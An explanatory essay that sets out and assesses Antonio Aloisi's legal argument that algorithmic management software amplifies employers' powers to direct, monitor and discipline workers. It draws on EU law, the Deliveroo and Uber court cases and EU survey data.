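# Antonio Aloisi's argument that algorithmic management amplifies employer powers

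## The employer's three powers and the legal limits on them

Algorithmic management is the use of software, with or without machine learning, to organise, monitor, evaluate or discipline workers. Antonio Aloisi, a labour law scholar at IE University in Madrid, argues that it expands powers the law already gives employers. Legislators, courts and unions set limits on those powers with human managers in mind, and Aloisi doubts that the limits still work when software does part of a manager's job.

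In *The laws and flaws of AI management in the workplace*, Aloisi mentions software that assigns shifts to domestic cleaners, times a maintenance worker's visit to a client, compares the performance of call-centre staff and sifts job applications. Lawyers often call such programs automated decision-making systems, meaning software that uses statistical estimates to make or support decisions about people. Supervisors did most of these things before computers, with rosters, stopwatches and personnel files. Judging the claim that employer powers have grown therefore requires knowing what those powers were, where they came from and what limited them.

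### Aloisi and his writings

Aloisi received a doctorate in business and social law from Bocconi University in Milan in 2018 and joined IE University a year later, according to IE University's profile *Antonio Aloisi*. He also advises the European Commission, the European Parliament and the International Labour Organization, so he takes part in the debate over EU rules as well as commenting on it. From 2020 to 2022 he held an EU research fellowship for a project called "Boss Ex Machina", his name for an employer made more powerful by software.

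Aloisi developed the argument across several works. In *Artificial Intelligence is watching you at work*, Aloisi and the Bocconi labour lawyer Elena Gramano (2019) argued that the combined data from badges, wearables and other devices lead to a "genetic variation" of employer powers. In the book *Your boss is an algorithm*, Aloisi and the labour lawyer Valerio De Stefano (2022) argued that digital tools are more likely to take over managers' roles than to cause mass unemployment. Aloisi (2023) set out the legal theory in a book chapter, *Boss ex machina*. *Regulating Algorithmic Management at Work in the European Union*, a 2022 manuscript published as a journal article in 2024, covers remedies. Most recently, in *AI at Work, Algorithmic Bosses, and the Ambivalence of Automation*, Aloisi and De Stefano (2025) returned to the question "what do bosses do?" and judged the existing safeguards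 ill-equipped.

### Why he starts from the contract

For a decade, much of the legal writing on companies such as Uber was about whether drivers and couriers are employees or self-employed. Aloisi thinks this debate barely touched on the prior question of what the employment contract is for. He points out that hierarchy at work is old and was created by law.

His explanation comes from economics. When a warehouse worker starts in January, neither she nor the firm can know which orders will arrive in June, who will be ill or what machine the firm will have bought. They could bargain afresh each time something changes, but they would have to gather information, negotiate terms and enforce the result every time. Economists call these burdens transaction costs. The two sides can reduce them by leaving the contract incomplete. The worker consents once, at the start, to follow instructions that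 nobody has yet written, and the employer fills the gaps later by giving orders.

Ronald Coase gave the classic version of this account in 1937, arguing that inside a firm the direction of an "entrepreneur-coordinator" replaces market transactions. Oliver Williamson later explained why the parties cannot write every contingency into the contract in advance. Aloisi draws on both and adds that the arrangement is legally very strange, because a contract normally changes only when both parties agree. An employee has to accept many changes she never individually agreed to, in exchange for economic security and a stable job.

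On Aloisi's account, employment law does more than protect the weaker party, which is often seen as its only purpose. The employment contract also lets an employer run a business without renegotiating the work every day. Aloisi grants that workers usually bargain from the weaker position, which he attributes partly to monopsony. He defines this as a market where employers outnumber workers, which is backwards. A monopsonist has power over wages because workers have few employers to choose from.

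The economic account explains why an employer should have some authority but does little to define how much. A firm that needs to move a worker to another aisle does not for that reason need to read her private messages. Aloisi therefore bases the case for limits on the general legal principles of dignity, equality, good faith, due process and proportionality. He considers the domination of one private party by another "only barely tolerable in liberal societies" and argues that the law has to keep it within reasonable bounds.

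The exchange of obedience for security also doesn't describe everyone who now takes orders. Aloisi notes that firms increasingly subject independent contractors to the degree of authority they once had only over employees. These firms gain that authority without providing the security employees get in return, which is why the dispute over who counts as an employee still comes up in his work, even though he sets it aside.

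### Directing, monitoring and disciplining

Aloisi divides the employer's authority, which lawyers also call managerial prerogatives, into three powers.

The power to direct lets an employer decide what workers do, in what order and by when. A supermarket manager uses this power when moving a cashier from the till to restocking shelves.

The power to monitor allows the employer to supervise and assess work, to check whether it was done as ordered. For example, a call-centre supervisor might listen in on a sample of calls.

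The power to discipline allows an employer to secure compliance through sanctions and rewards, such as a written warning for repeated lateness or a bonus for good attendance. Dismissal is the most severe sanction.

Aloisi warns against treating the three powers as "watertight compartments". For example, a hotel supervisor might tell a cleaner to finish each room in 25 minutes, inspect the rooms at noon and issue a warning if some are not ready. The order sets the standard for the inspection, the inspection supplies the evidence for the warning, and the prospect of a warning gives the cleaner a reason to follow the next order. More frequent inspections would put more pressure on the cleaner even if the order's wording stayed the same. This connection matters for the later argument because a tool that an employer buys only to measure work can also change how that employer directs and punishes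 workers.

In the journal article, Aloisi also counts recruitment among the employer's prerogatives, so the division into three powers is not entirely consistent. Including recruitment is hard to reconcile with an argument based on the employment contract, because an applicant has not yet agreed to obey the employer. An employer's freedom to pick its staff comes from the general freedom to choose with whom to contract, and the law limits it mainly through equality and data protection rules. Hiring software may raise problems as serious as those raised by scheduling software, but the incompleteness of the employment contract cannot explain them.

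Aloisi's concrete legal text is the Italian Civil Code of 1942. Three of its articles fit together:

- Under Article 2094, an employee is someone who binds herself, for pay, to contribute intellectual or manual work "under the management of" the entrepreneur. This is the worker's open-ended promise.
- Under Article 2086, the entrepreneur is "the head of the business", and her collaborators "hierarchically depend on her". This is the chain of command.
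- Under Article 2104, the employee must follow the instructions of the entrepreneur and also those of the managers and supervisors below her. This is the duty to obey, and it lets the employer delegate.

The employer therefore holds the power, and a shift supervisor only exercises it on the employer's behalf. Aloisi finds a fairly uniform model across legal systems, including the common law countries, and uses the Italian articles as an example of it. The articles also rest on the assumption that only people can pass on orders, which was true in 1942 but which he thinks software upsets.

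### The controlling factors

Aloisi calls the limits "controlling factors", and they differ from one power to another. The term covers mandatory rules in statutes, procedures that an employer must follow before acting, and checks that unions have won in collective agreements.

When directing work, an employer must respect the worker's professional standing and may not use a change of duties to demote her. For example, an employer can require an accountant to take on another client's books, but can't make her the receptionist because she complained. Aloisi also cites the rules on working time, which stop the employer from intruding on the rest of the worker's life, and a 2019 EU directive on predictable working conditions, which is meant to let people plan ahead.

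The main safeguard on monitoring is a requirement, in several countries, that the employer consult workers' representatives before switching the equipment on. In some countries, including Italy, the representatives can veto the tool. Lawyers call this stronger right codetermination, meaning that the representatives can approve or block certain management decisions. Under consultation, the employer has to hear them but then decides alone. Eurofound's *Employee monitoring*, from the EU agency for living and working conditions, describes a system in which an employer needs a works council's agreement to install video surveillance but can turn to the local labour inspectorate if there is no council or no agreement. In Spain, by contrast, a 2018 law requires consultation on video surveillance and location tracking.

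A second safeguard, according to Aloisi, is that an employer who gathers data in breach of these rules, or of data protection law, cannot use it as evidence in a disciplinary procedure. In the hotel example, if the supervisor's inspection was unlawful, the employer cannot use it to support the warning. The limit on monitoring therefore also protects the cleaner against discipline.

Of the three powers, discipline is subject to the most elaborate procedure. The sanction must match how serious the breach was. Before dismissing an employee for misconduct, the employer must give her the reasons and a chance to answer the evidence. Employers can lawfully dismiss employees everywhere in the EU. Aloisi observes that recent reforms have streamlined the remedies for unlawful dismissal, but the procedural and substantive rules still apply.

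Many of these factors govern how an employer reaches a decision more than what the decision is. Aloisi calls this process-based law, or "proceduralism", and considers it common to several fields of law in the EU. Its purpose is to make authority predictable, transparent and open to challenge. Its weakness is that it depends on information, because a worker can answer the evidence against her only if she knows that somebody has taken a decision, who it was and on what grounds. Aloisi expects software to do the most damage to workers' access to this information.

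The term "controlling factors" calls for caution because it covers both a veto and a duty to consult, which are very unequal protections. Aloisi and Gramano compared surveillance rules in France, Germany and Italy and found common elements and also loopholes. A general claim that the limits are under strain will be truer in some countries than in others, depending on how much the limits had achieved there.

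Some limits were practical rather than legal. In Wolters Kluwer's *Crossroads of Labour Law and Data Protection*, Gramano remarks that the physical workplace used to act as a natural limit on managers. They could supervise people on the premises during more or less identifiable hours, but had little means of monitoring them at home. That limit is now disappearing, and because legislation didn't create it, there is no statute to amend.

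### A law that grants and restrains

Aloisi writes that employment regulation has a "dual and ambivalent role", both legitimising and tempering one party's authority. The idea of ambivalence comes from the French labour lawyer Alain Supiot, whom Aloisi cites.

The same rule often protects the worker and gives the employer a decision that a court will respect. Where an employer must give reasons and a hearing before a dismissal, it may dismiss the worker once it has done so. Where the works council must approve a camera, its approval makes the camera lawful and lets the employer use the footage.

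Articles like 2086 and 2104 already give employers broad authority. If the limits on that authority stop working, employers become more powerful even though no statute has changed. Aloisi therefore does not need to show that software gives employers any new legal authority.

Aloisi uses "augmentation" to mean growth in the reach, speed and severity with which employers use their powers. A sceptic could object that the powers themselves have not grown, since employers are entitled to exactly what they were entitled to before. This seems right as a point of doctrine, and it is compatible with Aloisi's claim, which is about what employers can do in practice while their legal authority stays more or less constant. Proving that claim takes evidence from workplaces and courtrooms as well as legal texts.

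### Two ideas from outside employment law

Aloisi looks to data protection and equality law for ways to limit algorithmic management, and a few concepts from these fields recur throughout his work.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since 2018. Under Article 15, people can ask an organisation what data it holds about them. If the organisation makes automated decisions covered by Article 22, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. Under Article 22, nobody should in principle be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions, including one for decisions necessary for a contract, which an employer may well try to rely on. Even then, the person can demand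 human intervention, put her side of the case and contest the outcome.

The word "solely" limits Article 22 to fully automated decisions. Much of the software that Aloisi describes supports a manager's decision without replacing it, and a manager who gives a program's recommendation some real thought may take the decision outside Article 22. The GDPR is also a general law, written for customers and patients as much as for employees. *From 'general' to 'context-specific' data protection for workers*, an article on the spread of algorithmic management beyond platform companies, finds "structural deficits" in general data protection law when it is applied to the unequal power relations at work.

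Equality law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. In EU employment law, these characteristics are sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. Indirect discrimination arises when a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. For example, an employer that accepts only applicants taller than 1.80 metres has to justify the rule, because it excludes far more women than men. The excluded women do not have to prove that anyone intended this.

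## How software enlarges each power and weakens its limits

Suppose a supermarket cashier, Marta, has a contract that guarantees 16 hours a week, but she usually works 28. The chain rents software that draws up the roster, and staff see their shifts in an app. The employer has the same legal authority as when a store manager wrote the roster by hand, but the software lets it do more with that authority.

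### Direction

A manager who writes a roster by hand has to guess how busy Saturday will be, and if the guess is too high, the shop pays a cashier to stand idle. Aloisi points to scheduling programs such as Kronos, Onshift and Dayforce, which predict demand from data on customer preferences, business volumes and the weather. Employers use the predictions to adjust shifts and cut idle time. The cost of a quiet Saturday then moves from the shop to the cashier, who loses hours and pay.

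On Wednesday the forecast for Saturday changes to rain, so the software withdraws Marta's shift and offers her Sunday evening instead. She is free to decline, but the app shows her a "reliability score" that rises whenever she accepts an offer, and people with high scores see new shifts first. Kellogg, Valentine and Christin explain in *Algorithms at Work* (2020), a research review that Aloisi draws on, that employers can direct workers by restricting and recommending. Here, the software limits which shifts Marta sees, and the score gives her a reason to take them.

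The ban on demotion doesn't help Marta, because she is still a cashier. The 2019 directive on predictable working conditions comes closer to helping, since it lets workers with unpredictable schedules refuse an assignment that comes at too short notice or outside agreed hours, without adverse consequences. But Marta has received an offer, so she has no order to refuse. The directive also provides for compensation when an employer cancels a shift after a set deadline, but the chain has configured the software to cancel just before that deadline.

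### Monitoring

Software turns periodic monitoring into continuous monitoring because it can record everything, while a supervisor who listens in on calls hears only a sample. Aloisi adds that monitoring reaches new places and hours, since the boundary between work and private life has blurred. Workers supply part of the data themselves when they enter their availability, track their own activity or rate colleagues.

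Employers can also infer things nobody has observed. They once used surveillance data mainly to describe what had happened, but machine learning now helps them predict behaviour and career prospects, according to *Like a boss*, an essay on management by algorithm in The Progressive Post. Data protection law may not fully cover such inferences. Aloisi reports the view that the GDPR deals mostly with collecting data and leaves some of the later processing unregulated.

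Marta's app records that she took three hours to answer an offer that arrived at ten in the evening. After a few more slow replies, the software marks her as likely to resign, though she has no plans to leave, and the chain stops offering her training.

The works council approved the software two years ago as a tool for drawing up rosters. The vendor added the score and the resignation forecast later in an update. Consultation rules often cover changes to monitoring technology as well as its introduction, so the council could probably demand to be consulted. It hasn't, because nobody has told its members that the update did more than fix the calendar.

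### Discipline

Marta then declines three Sunday shifts in a row because she looks after her father on Sundays, and her score drops. By the time new shifts appear on her screen, colleagues with better scores have taken most of them. Her week shrinks from 28 hours to 17, which is still above the 16 the chain promised.

She has lost almost two-fifths of her pay. A written warning would have cost her nothing directly, but the chain would have had to name the breach and let her answer. A lower place in the queue is not formally a sanction, so the disciplinary procedure never starts. She also cannot argue that the penalty is disproportionate, because nobody has accused her of an offence.

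The GDPR's rule on automated decisions may not protect Marta, because the store manager presses "approve" on the roster every Friday and the chain can say that a person decided. A court might treat the click as a formality, but Marta would first have to know enough to bring a claim.

Kellogg and colleagues identify two techniques of algorithmic discipline, replacing and rewarding. Platform companies can replace a worker by deactivating the account through which she gets jobs. This is much like dismissal for the worker, but a company that treats her as self-employed will not follow a dismissal procedure.

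### Hiring

Employers use similar tools on people they have not yet hired. Aloisi describes software at every stage of recruitment, from targeting advertisements to screening applications and conducting remote interviews. Programs trained on data about past successful applicants tend to favour similar candidates.

Suppose Marta's chain advertises a vacancy online and the software shows it mainly to people similar to the chain's current cashiers, most of whom are under 40. A 58-year-old who would have applied never sees it. Equality law covers recruitment, but she has no rejection to contest and doesn't know she missed anything. Even a candidate who did apply could rarely get the data on all applicants that she would need to show a pattern.

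### Why the limits stop working

Marta asks the store manager why her hours have fallen. The manager truthfully answers that the system makes the roster. Aloisi calls the spread of algorithmic management "almost invisible and, by definition, faceless". Legal limits on employers mostly depend on an event, such as an order, a new camera or a warning, and on a person who can explain it. Marta can't point to such an event, and no single person decided to cut her hours.

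The vendor's engineers chose how heavily a declined shift counts, head office chose the settings, customers rated Marta's service, and colleagues who accepted Sunday shifts pushed her down the ranking. When so many parties share the authority, it is hard to reconstruct how a decision was made, and it gets harder with time. By the time Marta complains in May about a ranking from February, the vendor has changed the formula twice. For this reason, Aloisi thinks it naive to concentrate on revealing the core of an algorithm.

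Her colleague Jonas has seen what happened to her, so he never declines a Sunday shift. The chain gets him to work Sundays without giving an order or imposing a sanction, so a court has nothing to review. Aloisi calls this "preventive compliance". It may be the most troubling step in his argument, but it's also the hardest to prove, because a worker who complies out of fear looks just like one who is happy to work Sundays. Workers also resist, both individually and collectively, and Kellogg and colleagues found so much of this resistance that they coined a word for it, "algoactivism".

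Aloisi writes that algorithmic management lets employers avoid the legal rules. This is true of the disciplinary procedure, which doesn't apply to Marta's lost hours, but less true of the other safeguards. The consultation rules and the GDPR may both cover her case. So may the ban on indirect discrimination, because women care for relatives more often than men and a penalty for declining Sundays could put them at a disadvantage. Marta can't use any of these safeguards without knowing how the score works. A duty to inform her would fix much of that, but the disciplinary procedure still wouldn't apply, because a lower ranking would not count as a sanction.

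### Mutation, augmentation and the self-employed

Aloisi describes the main legacy of platform work as both a "mutation" and an "augmentation" of managerial authority. "Augmentation" means that this authority grows, and "mutation" means that it changes form, as when a score replaces a warning.

He uses the two words together, but his legal argument seems to depend mostly on the mutation. If software only let employers do more of what they already did, the existing limits would apply more often. A chain that issued ten times as many warnings, for example, would have to hold ten times as many hearings. It avoids hearings only because it no longer needs to issue warnings.

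The change of form also explains how companies exercise authority over people who have no employment contract. A company can give binding orders only to people who have agreed to obey, but it can use a ranking to put pressure on anyone who depends on its app for income. Aloisi argues that digital devices have extended subordination to the self-employed. Meanwhile, some employees now arrange their own hours and work from home, so the degree of control is a less reliable sign of who is an employee.

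Courts have partly adapted by accepting that a company can exercise traditional hierarchical power through digital tools. But a self-employed courier who fails to convince a court that the company has this power over her is worse off than Marta, because the company can cut her work in the same way and she has no guaranteed 16 hours.

### Taylorism and the objection that nothing is new

In the decades around 1900, the American engineer Frederick Taylor broke factory jobs down into their smallest physical movements so that employers could impose the "one best way" of doing them. Many writers see algorithmic management as a continuation of his method and call it "digital Taylorism". Aloisi describes it more broadly as the latest version of a "die-hard command-and-control approach" to managing people. He thinks it deepens hierarchies but does little for well-being or competitiveness.

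The comparison with Taylor holds only in part. Molè (2024), in *Commodified, Outsourced Authority*, uses Philip Agre's social computing research to explain the difference. Software also divides work into units, but they are units of data, and workers can act more spontaneously as long as they stay within the parameters. The supermarket, for example, counts the items Marta scans per minute but lets her decide how to move her hands, which Taylor would have prescribed.

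Rani and Williams, in *From Taylorism to Algorithmic Management*, conclude from the historical literature that many of the tools continue long-standing trends in workplace surveillance, so a critic may ask why they deserve special concern. Alarm about machines at work also has a long history. Zoé Bernicchia-Freeman's 2023 review of *Your boss is an algorithm* opens with a 1964 cover of the German weekly *Der Spiegel*, on which a robot has taken a worker's place on the assembly line, and a very similar cover from over fifty years later. Those covers express a fear that machines will take workers' jobs, while the book is mainly about machines that do the boss's job.

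The history that Kellogg and colleagues recount supports the critic more than Aloisi acknowledges, because it shows that neither direction without orders nor constant measurement is new. Assembly lines set the pace of work without anyone giving an order. By the early 1990s, researchers were already writing about employers who recorded response times and the time people spent away from their terminals.

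Aloisi concedes that managers have always had wide discretion and that the imbalance of power is old, but he replies that software is more powerful and harder to decipher than a human boss. His point about software being harder to decipher is the stronger one. Everyone on an assembly line could see how fast the belt moved, and a union could bargain over its speed. Marta doesn't know how much declining a Sunday shift counts against her, and it may count differently against Jonas. Aloisi's reply works for software that ranks individuals by undisclosed criteria, but it is much weaker for a program that publishes the same fixed roster to everybody.

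### The objection that human managers are biased too

A store manager who disliked Marta could have cut her hours without any software. Defenders of automated decisions often point this out, and add that a program might avoid managers' favouritism and prejudice.

Aloisi accepts that managers are far from perfect but accuses enthusiasts for algorithmic management of a "double standard", because they compare the best that software might one day achieve with the worst of what people do now. Legal systems also have long experience of dealing with human failings, and, unlike a program, a manager who expects to answer for a decision has a reason to take care over it.

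He is also concerned about scale. A prejudiced manager harms the staff of one shop, but if the chain's formula unfairly penalises people who can't work Sundays, it does so in all 400 shops at once. The skewed results may then end up in the data used for later decisions. Managers may not step in, because they hesitate to overrule an expensive system they presume is infallible.

This rebuts the view that software is fair by nature, but it doesn't show that software is less fair than the managers it replaces. Comparing a badly designed score with a conscientious, accountable manager applies the double standard in reverse. Scale also makes errors faster to correct, since the chain could fix its formula in 400 shops in an afternoon, while retraining 400 managers would take far longer. And a formula can leave records, which a manager's private dislike seldom does, though they are of little use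 to Marta unless somebody outside management can read them.

### Vendors, reviewers and the managers themselves

Marta's employer did not write the formula that cut her hours. Molè argues that legal research has concentrated on limiting employers' power and has often overlooked the companies that supply the tools, whose products Molè calls "bosses-as-a-service". In October 2024, Amazon's online marketplace for business software offered a year of Cogito Dialog, which analyses call-centre workers' tone of voice, for $200,000. Another product, Calabrio ONE, was priced separately for each managerial function, at $492 a year for quality management and $468 a year for workforce management.

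An employer that buys the software gets a dashboard but has little influence over what counts as a friendly tone, because the vendor has already defined it. Molè concludes that employers mostly validate the results and so share their authority with the vendor.

Aloisi counts programmers and providers among those responsible, and he lists scattered authority among the reasons the limits fail. But Molè has found a real weakness in the idea of augmented employer powers, because an employer that can't explain its own ratings has lost some control over its standards, even though it has gained control over its workers.

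However, "shared authority" is too strong as a legal description. Cogito's maker cannot discipline anyone, the employer can cancel the subscription, and Molè agrees that the employer remains responsible for employment decisions. Molè also relies heavily on product pages for the two main examples and leaves open whether the tools work as advertised.

Killoran and Park (2025), in *Media Review*, make almost the opposite complaint about *Your boss is an algorithm*. They accept the book's case that governments need to intervene, but they think its emphasis on regulation plays down the responsibility of the organisations that adopt these systems. They write that a company is not an "innocent bystander" with no choice but to buy surveillance tools to stay competitive. The point applies to Marta's chain, which could turn the score off at any time.

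The two reviewers also observe that most of the book's regulatory material concerns gig workers. *Unveiling ‘Algorithm Governance’* likewise cites Aloisi and De Stefano for the idea that labour platforms are the new "bosses". Aloisi regards platforms as a testing ground for practices now spreading to ordinary workplaces, but this is a factual claim that legal reasoning alone can't establish.

In their 2025 chapter, Aloisi and De Stefano come closer to Molè's account, describing managers and workers as "simultaneously augmented and disempowered". Marta's store manager can now see every cashier's scanning speed and predicted risk of resignation, which no previous manager could. But she cannot change the formula, and if she overrides the ranking to give Marta extra hours, she has to justify it to head office. The Progressive Post had gone further and called managers "superfluous".

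Managers exercise a power that belongs to the employer, so that power can grow even as their own discretion shrinks. This weakens safeguards that depend on a manager who can listen to a worker and change the decision. Marta's store manager may listen sympathetically, but she may still work 17 hours the following week.

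## What lawsuits, interviews and surveys show

Until November 2020, Deliveroo's couriers in Italy worked under a score much like the one in the invented example of Marta. Three unions sued the company over it.

### Deliveroo's ranking in Bologna

Deliveroo's riders signed contracts as self-employed workers. They could log in whenever they liked and hope for orders, or book sessions in advance. Every Sunday afternoon, Deliveroo notified each rider through the app when she could start booking on Monday. Riders with the best scores could book from 11:00, and the rest had to wait until 15:00 or 17:00. Deliveroo offered only as many sessions as it expected to need, so the later groups chose from what was left.

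Purificato (2021) explains in *Behind the scenes of Deliveroo's algorithm* that the score had two parts. "Reliability" fell when a rider booked a session but did not log in within its first 15 minutes. She could log in only from inside the delivery zone. "Participation" measured how often she was available at the busiest times, from 8 to 10 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays. She could cancel a session without penalty up to 24 hours before it started.

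If a rider has booked Friday evening but joins a strike that day and doesn't log in, her reliability score falls, and the booking calendar may open to her at 15:00 instead of 11:00. She then finds fewer sessions and earns less. The same happens if she doesn't log in because she has the flu or her child is ill.

The unions, all local branches of the CGIL confederation, sued in December 2019. They left aside whether riders were employees and argued that the ranking was discriminatory. This proved sensible, because the ban on discrimination clearly covers self-employed riders too. By contrast, in February 2021 a court in Florence refused to hear unions that had sued Deliveroo under the Italian statute against anti-union conduct, holding that the statute protects only employees. A Milan court took the opposite view a month later.

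On 31 December 2020 the Tribunale di Bologna, the city's court of first instance, ruled for the unions. Italian law forbids discrimination on grounds of personal belief, and the country's highest court had already held that this includes union membership. Deliveroo's rule applied to everyone, but it put strikers at a particular disadvantage because going on strike meant missing shifts. The judge therefore found indirect discrimination. The system deducted the same points whether a rider was absent for a trivial reason or was exercising her constitutional right to strike. Purificato notes that, according to a witness, Deliveroo could prevent the loss of points in two situations, when a rider with consecutive shifts had an accident and when the system had a fault. The company was therefore able to treat absences differently depending on their cause.

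Deliveroo replied that riders could cancel up to the start without losing points, but its contract and website contradicted this. It also suggested that strikers could log in and then deliver nothing, but this would have required them to travel to work to strike. Finally, Deliveroo argued that the case had become pointless because the company had abolished the ranking on 2 November 2020. The judge disagreed because the unions also wanted a declaration and damages. She ordered Deliveroo to publish the decision on its website and in a national newspaper, and to compensate the unions for non-financial harm.

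The case shows that a company can penalise absence without issuing a warning, much as Aloisi describes. It doesn't show how often this happened. DP Tribune's *Italian court rules against 'discriminatory' Deliveroo rider ranking algorithm* quotes a statement in which Deliveroo complained that the trial had not produced "a single case of objective and real discrimination". This is a weak legal defence, because a rule can be indirectly discriminatory if it may put a group at a disadvantage. But it is a fair point about the evidence, because nobody counted the riders who lost sessions after a strike and, as the employers' organisation IOE points out, the court could not review the algorithm. The judge relied on the published rules and on witnesses, and held Deliveroo's failure to explain the system against it.

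### Uber and Ola in Amsterdam

Deliveroo's riders knew the main rules of their ranking. Drivers for Uber and its competitor Ola knew much less, so they sued for information under the GDPR. The two sides argued mostly about whether the companies' decisions were fully automated and significantly affected the drivers.

*The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) summarises three judgments that the Amsterdam District Court gave in March 2021. Two of them concerned access to data, which the drivers wanted partly as evidence that they were employees. The drivers failed to persuade the court that Uber's matching of drivers with passengers affected them significantly, or that Ola's earnings profiles, detection of irregularities or assignment of trips did. But Ola's software also deducted money automatically from a driver's pay when it classed a ride as invalid.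 The court considered this significant and ordered Ola to disclose the main criteria and the part each played in the decision. Gellert and colleagues believed that no court in Europe had recognised such a right to an explanation before.

The third judgment was about "robo-firing". Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It told the court that software only flagged suspicious activity and that employees on an "Operational Risk team" made the decisions. Dutch courts treat a statement as proven if the other side doesn't contest it, and the drivers didn't contest this one. The court concluded that people had made the decisions and that Uber owed no explanation. It is understandable that the drivers didn't contest Uber's statement, since they would have needed to know how its team worked to do so.

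On 14 April 2021, a month later, the same court reached the opposite result in a separate case and ordered Uber to reinstate drivers whom an algorithm had dismissed (UK Human Rights Blog, *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm*, 2021). Uber had not defended that case, so the court heard only the drivers' account, and the ruling provides little evidence of how Uber's reviewers really worked.

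On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided appeals in all three of the March cases, largely in the drivers' favour. The drivers who appealed were based in the UK, except for one in Portugal. The court found that Uber's human reviews were little more than "a purely symbolic act", according to the London barristers' chambers Fountain Court. It also took a much broader view than the lower court of which decisions were automated and significant. These included assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, scoring the probability of fraud and deactivating accounts, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports. The lower court had thought the assignment of rides too minor to count.

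The court also held that companies can't use trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining such decisions. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that Uber did not comply with the ruling on deactivated accounts, and that in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day.

The appeal supports Aloisi's worry that a company can put a person between the software and the worker without giving that person much to decide. It is also evidence that older safeguards can work, because the drivers won with a general data protection law from 2016. However, they needed two appeals on access to data and a third on deactivation, which four people brought. Those four had asked for information, so winning did not give them their accounts back.

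### What the lawsuits leave out

A lawsuit needs a worker who has been harmed and someone willing to pay for the case, so milder cases rarely reach court. Unions brought the Bologna case, and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers obtain their data, brought the Amsterdam appeals on the drivers' behalf. All of these disputes also come from platform work, which accounts for only 2–5% of EU employment according to Eurofound. Aloisi concedes that reporting on algorithmic management is "often anecdotal".

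A second problem seems more serious for his thesis. Deliveroo and Uber treated these workers as self-employed, so the companies never accepted that a disciplinary procedure applied. The cases show what software can do where the limits of employment law are missing or disputed, but Aloisi also claims that those limits fail for employees like Marta, to whom they undoubtedly apply.

In *Between control and participation*, Krzywdzinski (2024) followed the introduction of algorithmic management in logistics and found that managers, engineers, data scientists and workers negotiated over its goals, the production of data and the analysis. He concludes that the politics of these ordinary workplaces differ significantly from those of platform companies.

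### Aloisi's interviews in Italy and Spain

Aloisi tried to fill this gap during his "Boss Ex Machina" fellowship by collecting the experiences of private-sector employees in Italy and Spain, from CV filtering to dismissal. All worked for companies with modern, though not necessarily digital, personnel practices. He presented the results in October 2022 in slides titled *Algorithmic management meets EU law*. Neither the slides nor his project report gives the number of employees, so readers cannot judge how varied the group was.

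Aloisi found "scarce penetration of modern tools", even though he had chosen companies with modern practices. Employees described micromanagement, constant instructions and excessive duties to report on their own work. Some of the technology worked badly and some of the data was meaningless, but managers still used it to expand their authority and make it routine. Their control reached beyond the workplace and working hours. Aloisi concluded that organisational structure explained the effect on working conditions more than the new practices did.

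This supports Aloisi in one respect. Employers evidently don't need machine learning to extend their powers, and a compulsory weekly spreadsheet may be enough. His concern therefore applies to far more workplaces than just those with sophisticated ranking systems.

But it also weakens the part of his argument that depends on software being different from other management tools. If structure matters more than tools, a firm that already micromanages will use a new program to micromanage more, while another firm may buy the same program and change little. Software then amplifies differences between employers as well as employers' power. His point that software is hard to decipher doesn't apply to a clumsy reporting form, which employees understand but resent.

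Aloisi's interviews also had no comparison group, so employees in firms without such tools might have complained just as much. People can describe only what they notice, so if algorithmic management is as invisible as Aloisi thinks, interviews will miss some of it. His fellowship ended in August 2022, before AI chatbots became common at work.

### How common algorithmic management is

Surveys can show more about ordinary workplaces, but their results depend heavily on how they define algorithmic management. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, cites the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, which found that 42.3% of EU workers were affected, from 27% in Greece to 70% in Denmark. It also cites a Eurobarometer figure of 51.3%. The literature review in Eurofound's *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue* (2026) likewise uses a broad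 definition, which includes simple rule-based programs as well as systems that learn. Such a definition suits Aloisi's interviews because most of the tools described in them were basic.

The most detailed figures come from AIM-WORK, a telephone survey of 70,316 people in all 27 member states in late 2024 and early 2025. Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*, published the first results for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's research service. Aloisi was one of the experts who commented on the questionnaire and the report. The researchers counted digital monitoring separately, because they did not want to put a firm that only logs working hours in the same category as one that ranks its staff. They asked about eight automated practices:

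| Automated practice | EU | Spain | Denmark | Greece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allocating working time | 24% | 32% | 24% | 10% |
| Allocating tasks | 21% | 30% | 23% | 7% |
| Giving rewards, such as points or stars | 13% | 21% | 8% | 7% |
| Comparing workers, as in a ranking | 12% | 12% | 10% | 4% |
| Giving instructions | 10% | 13% | 9% | 4% |
| Cancelling shifts because of ratings | 7% | 16% | 5% | 2% |
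| Setting the pace of work | 5% | 7% | 3% | 2% |
| Using online customer ratings | 4% | 6% | 1% | 3% |

Denmark ranks first in the Working Conditions Survey, but here it is close to the EU average for schedules and tasks and below it for everything else. That survey's broader question evidently covers a lot of ordinary digital work.

Rosters made by software are therefore fairly common, but the kind of ranking that hurts Marta is not. Still, about 7% of workers is a far larger group than lawsuits about couriers would suggest. The survey also gives some support to Aloisi's view that platform practices are spreading. Workers whose only digital tool at work is a phone or another mobile device reported an average of 1.62 of the eight practices, compared with 0.95 for all workers. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues liken this to how platforms manage drivers and couriers.

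AIM-WORK has covered the whole EU only once, so it can't show whether employer powers have grown. It also relies on workers to recognise automation, so Marta would probably report the automatic roster but not the resignation forecast, which nobody has told her about.

### Autonomy, stress and the problem of cause

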